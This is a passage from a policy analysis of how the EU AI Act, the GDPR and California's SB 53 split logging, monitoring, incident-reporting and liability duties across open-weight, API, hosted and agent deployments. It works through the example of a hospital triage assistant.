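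The exemption does not apply if the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The largest open-weight models probably exceed that. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in detail and lists four dangers that developers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to restrict the model or withhold it.

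Twenty-four developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the code, but Meta has refused. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates a legal presumption of compliance. The preamble to the European Union's July amendment states that codes of practice create no such presumption, so signing seems to be a weaker legal defence than their article suggests.

Anyone who supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access to supply. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A developer whose model thousands of strangers have downloaded doesn't know which of them use it in high-risk systems, so it is hard to see how it could sign an agreement with each. The July amendment allows fines for breaking the written agreement requirement,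 but only once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

### What applies in December 2026

The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their regulators.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
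| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, including their logs | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the last group. The rule on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems was not postponed, but the article that defines which systems are high-risk was, so the reporting rule presumably applies to no systems until that article takes effect.

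The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This may favour downloaded models. A private clinic that keeps the same weights can show that its system hasn't changed, but if a host replaces the model behind an API, the clinic may have to argue about whether the change was significant.

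### One hospital assistant, built four ways

Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants an assistant that reads the notes of patients waiting in its emergency department and suggests whom a doctor should see first. This use is high-risk however the hospital builds the assistant. An assistant that only drafted letters to patients about parking probably wouldn't be high-risk.

The hospital could download an open-weight model and build the assistant on its own servers. It could build the same assistant on a developer's API, or buy a finished app that a vendor runs. It could also buy an agent, whose software runs on the hospital's machines, calls a model elsewhere, and orders blood tests as well as ranking patients. Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties would fall roughly as follows:

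| | Downloaded model | API | Hosted app | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the system | Hospital | Hospital | Vendor | Vendor, unless the hospital modifies it substantially |
| Keeps the logs | Hospital | Hospital | Mostly the vendor | Mostly the hospital |
| Monitors the system in use | Hospital | Hospital | Vendor and hospital | Vendor and hospital |
| Reports serious incidents | Hospital | Hospital | Both | Both |
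| Likely to face claims for harm | Hospital | Hospital, perhaps the model's developer | Hospital and vendor | Hospital and vendor |

The first two columns are nearly the same because in both cases the hospital built the system. Like a software company, it has to assess the assistant before using it, monitor it afterwards and write its technical documentation. Many hospitals couldn't do this, which is a good reason for them to buy a finished product.

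The hospital's practical position still differs a lot between those two columns. If it downloads the model, it decides when the model changes, and nobody outside the hospital sees the patients' notes. If it uses an API, the host receives every request but has no duty under Articles 12, 19 or 26 to keep any of them, because the host is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hospital's system. The host may therefore store nothing, although it is best placed to compare the hospital's traffic with other customers'.

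Suppose a clerk uses the assistant to read a neighbour's medical notes. In the first two versions, the hospital will find out only if it chose to log who asked for what. Article 12 doesn't clearly require such logging. With the hosted app, the vendor may have the evidence but not know that the patient is the clerk's neighbour. The agent leaves traces in several places, including the laboratory's system if the clerk orders a test.

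If something goes seriously wrong with the app or the agent, the hospital has to tell the vendor first and then any importer or distributor and the authorities, as the German engineering association VDE explains. The vendor has to report as well. If the vendor also developed the model, its report normally goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the vendor or its representative is based. For a French hospital with an Irish vendor, that is Ireland. The hospital itself stays under French supervision. (If the assistant is a medical device, national authorities supervise the vendor too.)

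The agent also depends on companies that the Act barely covers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of agents' tools are often neither model providers nor system providers. If a faulty connector sends a blood test order for the wrong patient, the connector's maker may have only the duties in its contract with the vendor.

### Who answers if a patient dies

Suppose the assistant puts a man with a torn artery at the bottom of the list, and he dies before a doctor sees him. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, it doesn't give his family a right to sue, so they would have to rely on other law.

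They would probably claim against the hospital first, under French medical liability rules. If the hospital bought the assistant, they might also sue the vendor over a defective product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who published a model would be much safer from such a claim than a company that sold one.

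Without the logs, the family may be unable to show whether the assistant ranked the man last or a nurse overruled it. In the first two versions, only the organisation they are suing has those logs.

### When one law says keep and another says delete

Patients' notes are also subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, which the AI Act leaves intact. The GDPR divides responsibility differently, between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

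The hospital is the controller in all four versions, because it decides to rank patients using their notes. If it runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it needs no processor for this. The API's host and the app's vendor are normally processors, and each needs a contract that limits what it may do with the notes.

A company can be a processor for one task and a controller for another. A vendor that used the notes to train its next model would be pursuing its own purpose and would need its own legal basis. A host that searches the hospital's requests for misuse under its own rules may be a controller for that search, even though the search is for safety. This gives hospitals another reason to prefer arrangements in which they hold the logs themselves.

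The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and patients can ask an organisation to erase their data. Suppose that two months after a visit, a patient asks the hospital to delete their data from the assistant's logs. Once the AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months applies, the hospital can refuse for the entries it must keep, because the right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations. Until that duty applies, the hospital needs another reason to refuse, such as French rules on medical records.

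The exception doesn't justify keeping everything. The hospital could record the time, the model version, the ranking and a patient number, and leave the notes in the medical file. That would be enough to reconstruct most errors without creating a second copy of every patient's history. After six months, the hospital would have to delete these entries unless it still had a lawful reason to keep them, such as a pending claim.

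The two duties conflict more directly when the hospital leaves its vendor. As controller, the hospital can tell the vendor to delete all the hospital's data, but as provider, the vendor has to keep the logs under its control. The GDPR lets a processor keep data that other laws require it to keep, so the vendor should keep the logs and delete everything else. The AI Office can also order companies under its supervision to retain data it needs for an investigation. Such an order, like the court order in The New York Times' case, can't recover text that nobody stored.

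Agents make these rules even harder to apply. A hospital usually has to assess the privacy risks before using a system like this one. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such assessments assume a fairly stable set of uses, whereas an agent may open files that nobody expected it to need. The hospital can update its assessment only if it notices that the agent has opened them.

### California's rules for large developers

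California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes much lighter duties on fewer companies. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and protect employees who raise safety concerns. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

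These duties are the same whether a developer publishes its weights or keeps them behind an API. SB 53 doesn't require a hospital that uses the model to log anything, and it places no duties on a firm like the one behind the study-help app. Claims for harm fall under ordinary law, which British Columbia is relying on in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in basing duties on the developer's size, because regulators don't have to predict what people will use an agent for. The disadvantage is that a small company can build a very capable agent on somebody else's model and have no duties.

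A law that treats every deployment architecture alike also has less effect than it appears to. Two developers may both have to report incidents, but only the one that runs an API can look for them in its own traffic.

(SB 53 doesn't give California a way to switch a model off. When the federal government wanted to stop access to Fable 5, it used export controls.)

### Should duties follow control?

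One view is that the law should give each duty to whoever can carry it out. A duty to monitor is pointless if the company can't see how its model is used. Gardhouse and colleagues use this reasoning to criticise the AI Act for requiring too little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. The Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, but they think it doesn't clearly require a deployer, such as a hospital, to put complicated oversight measures into practice. For example, the vendor might build in an approval step before each blood test, and the hospital might let its staff approve the tests without checking them.

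The new ban on sexual images is an example of a law based on control. It covers systems built to produce such images, as well as systems that predictably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The amendment's preamble suggests that providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or web interface may have to track and report misuse. A provider's duties after someone bypasses its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example.

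Critics of this approach object that a company can then shed duties by giving up control. The Code of Practice partly supports this objection. It requires developers to protect a model's weights against copying until they securely delete or publish them, so a developer can end the duty by publishing the weights. Similarly, a host that promises to store nothing has fewer records to search, hand over or be blamed for ignoring.

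The other objection is that some deployers have to answer for models they can't inspect. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, imagines a company that runs a country's payment system and uses a foreign vendor's model to sort disputed transactions. The national regulator expects the company to validate the model, monitor it and hold its board accountable, but the vendor controls the model, the servers and the updates. If the model starts recommending too many holds on one kind of merchant's payments, the company can search its own logs. But it can't see the model's internal workings, and it may be unable to reproduce the error because the vendor has since changed the model.

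Lim argues that the company can make up for some of this. It can negotiate for complete logs, warning of model changes and a right to audit, and it can route the assistant's actions through its own software, which can block them. If that isn't enough, it can limit what the assistant is allowed to do. A national payment system probably has the bargaining power to get these terms. A small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, so it benefits more from the AI Act's requirement for a written agreement, provided regulators enforce it. The AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

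When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over how the model is used. A hospital that runs the model gains control, because it can keep the model version unchanged, run its own tests and keep every record. It is fairly reasonable to move duties to the hospital as well, if it has the staff to use that control.

Assigning duties to whoever controls the model doesn't work for deliberate misuse. When a criminal downloads the model, control passes to the person the law is trying to stop. The developer, before release, is the last organisation that could have acted and that a regulator could realistically hold to a duty. The strongest version of the principle therefore also covers the decision to give up control. A developer that can't monitor its model after release should have to do more beforehand, as Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend.

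The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess them before release, even if they plan to publish the weights. Stricter rules would delay or prevent releases that hospitals and researchers would have used well, and would do little about a developer outside Europe that ignored them. European authorities can order a company to withdraw a model and may be able to make it restrict access to an API, but neither they nor the developer can recall copies that people have already downloaded.
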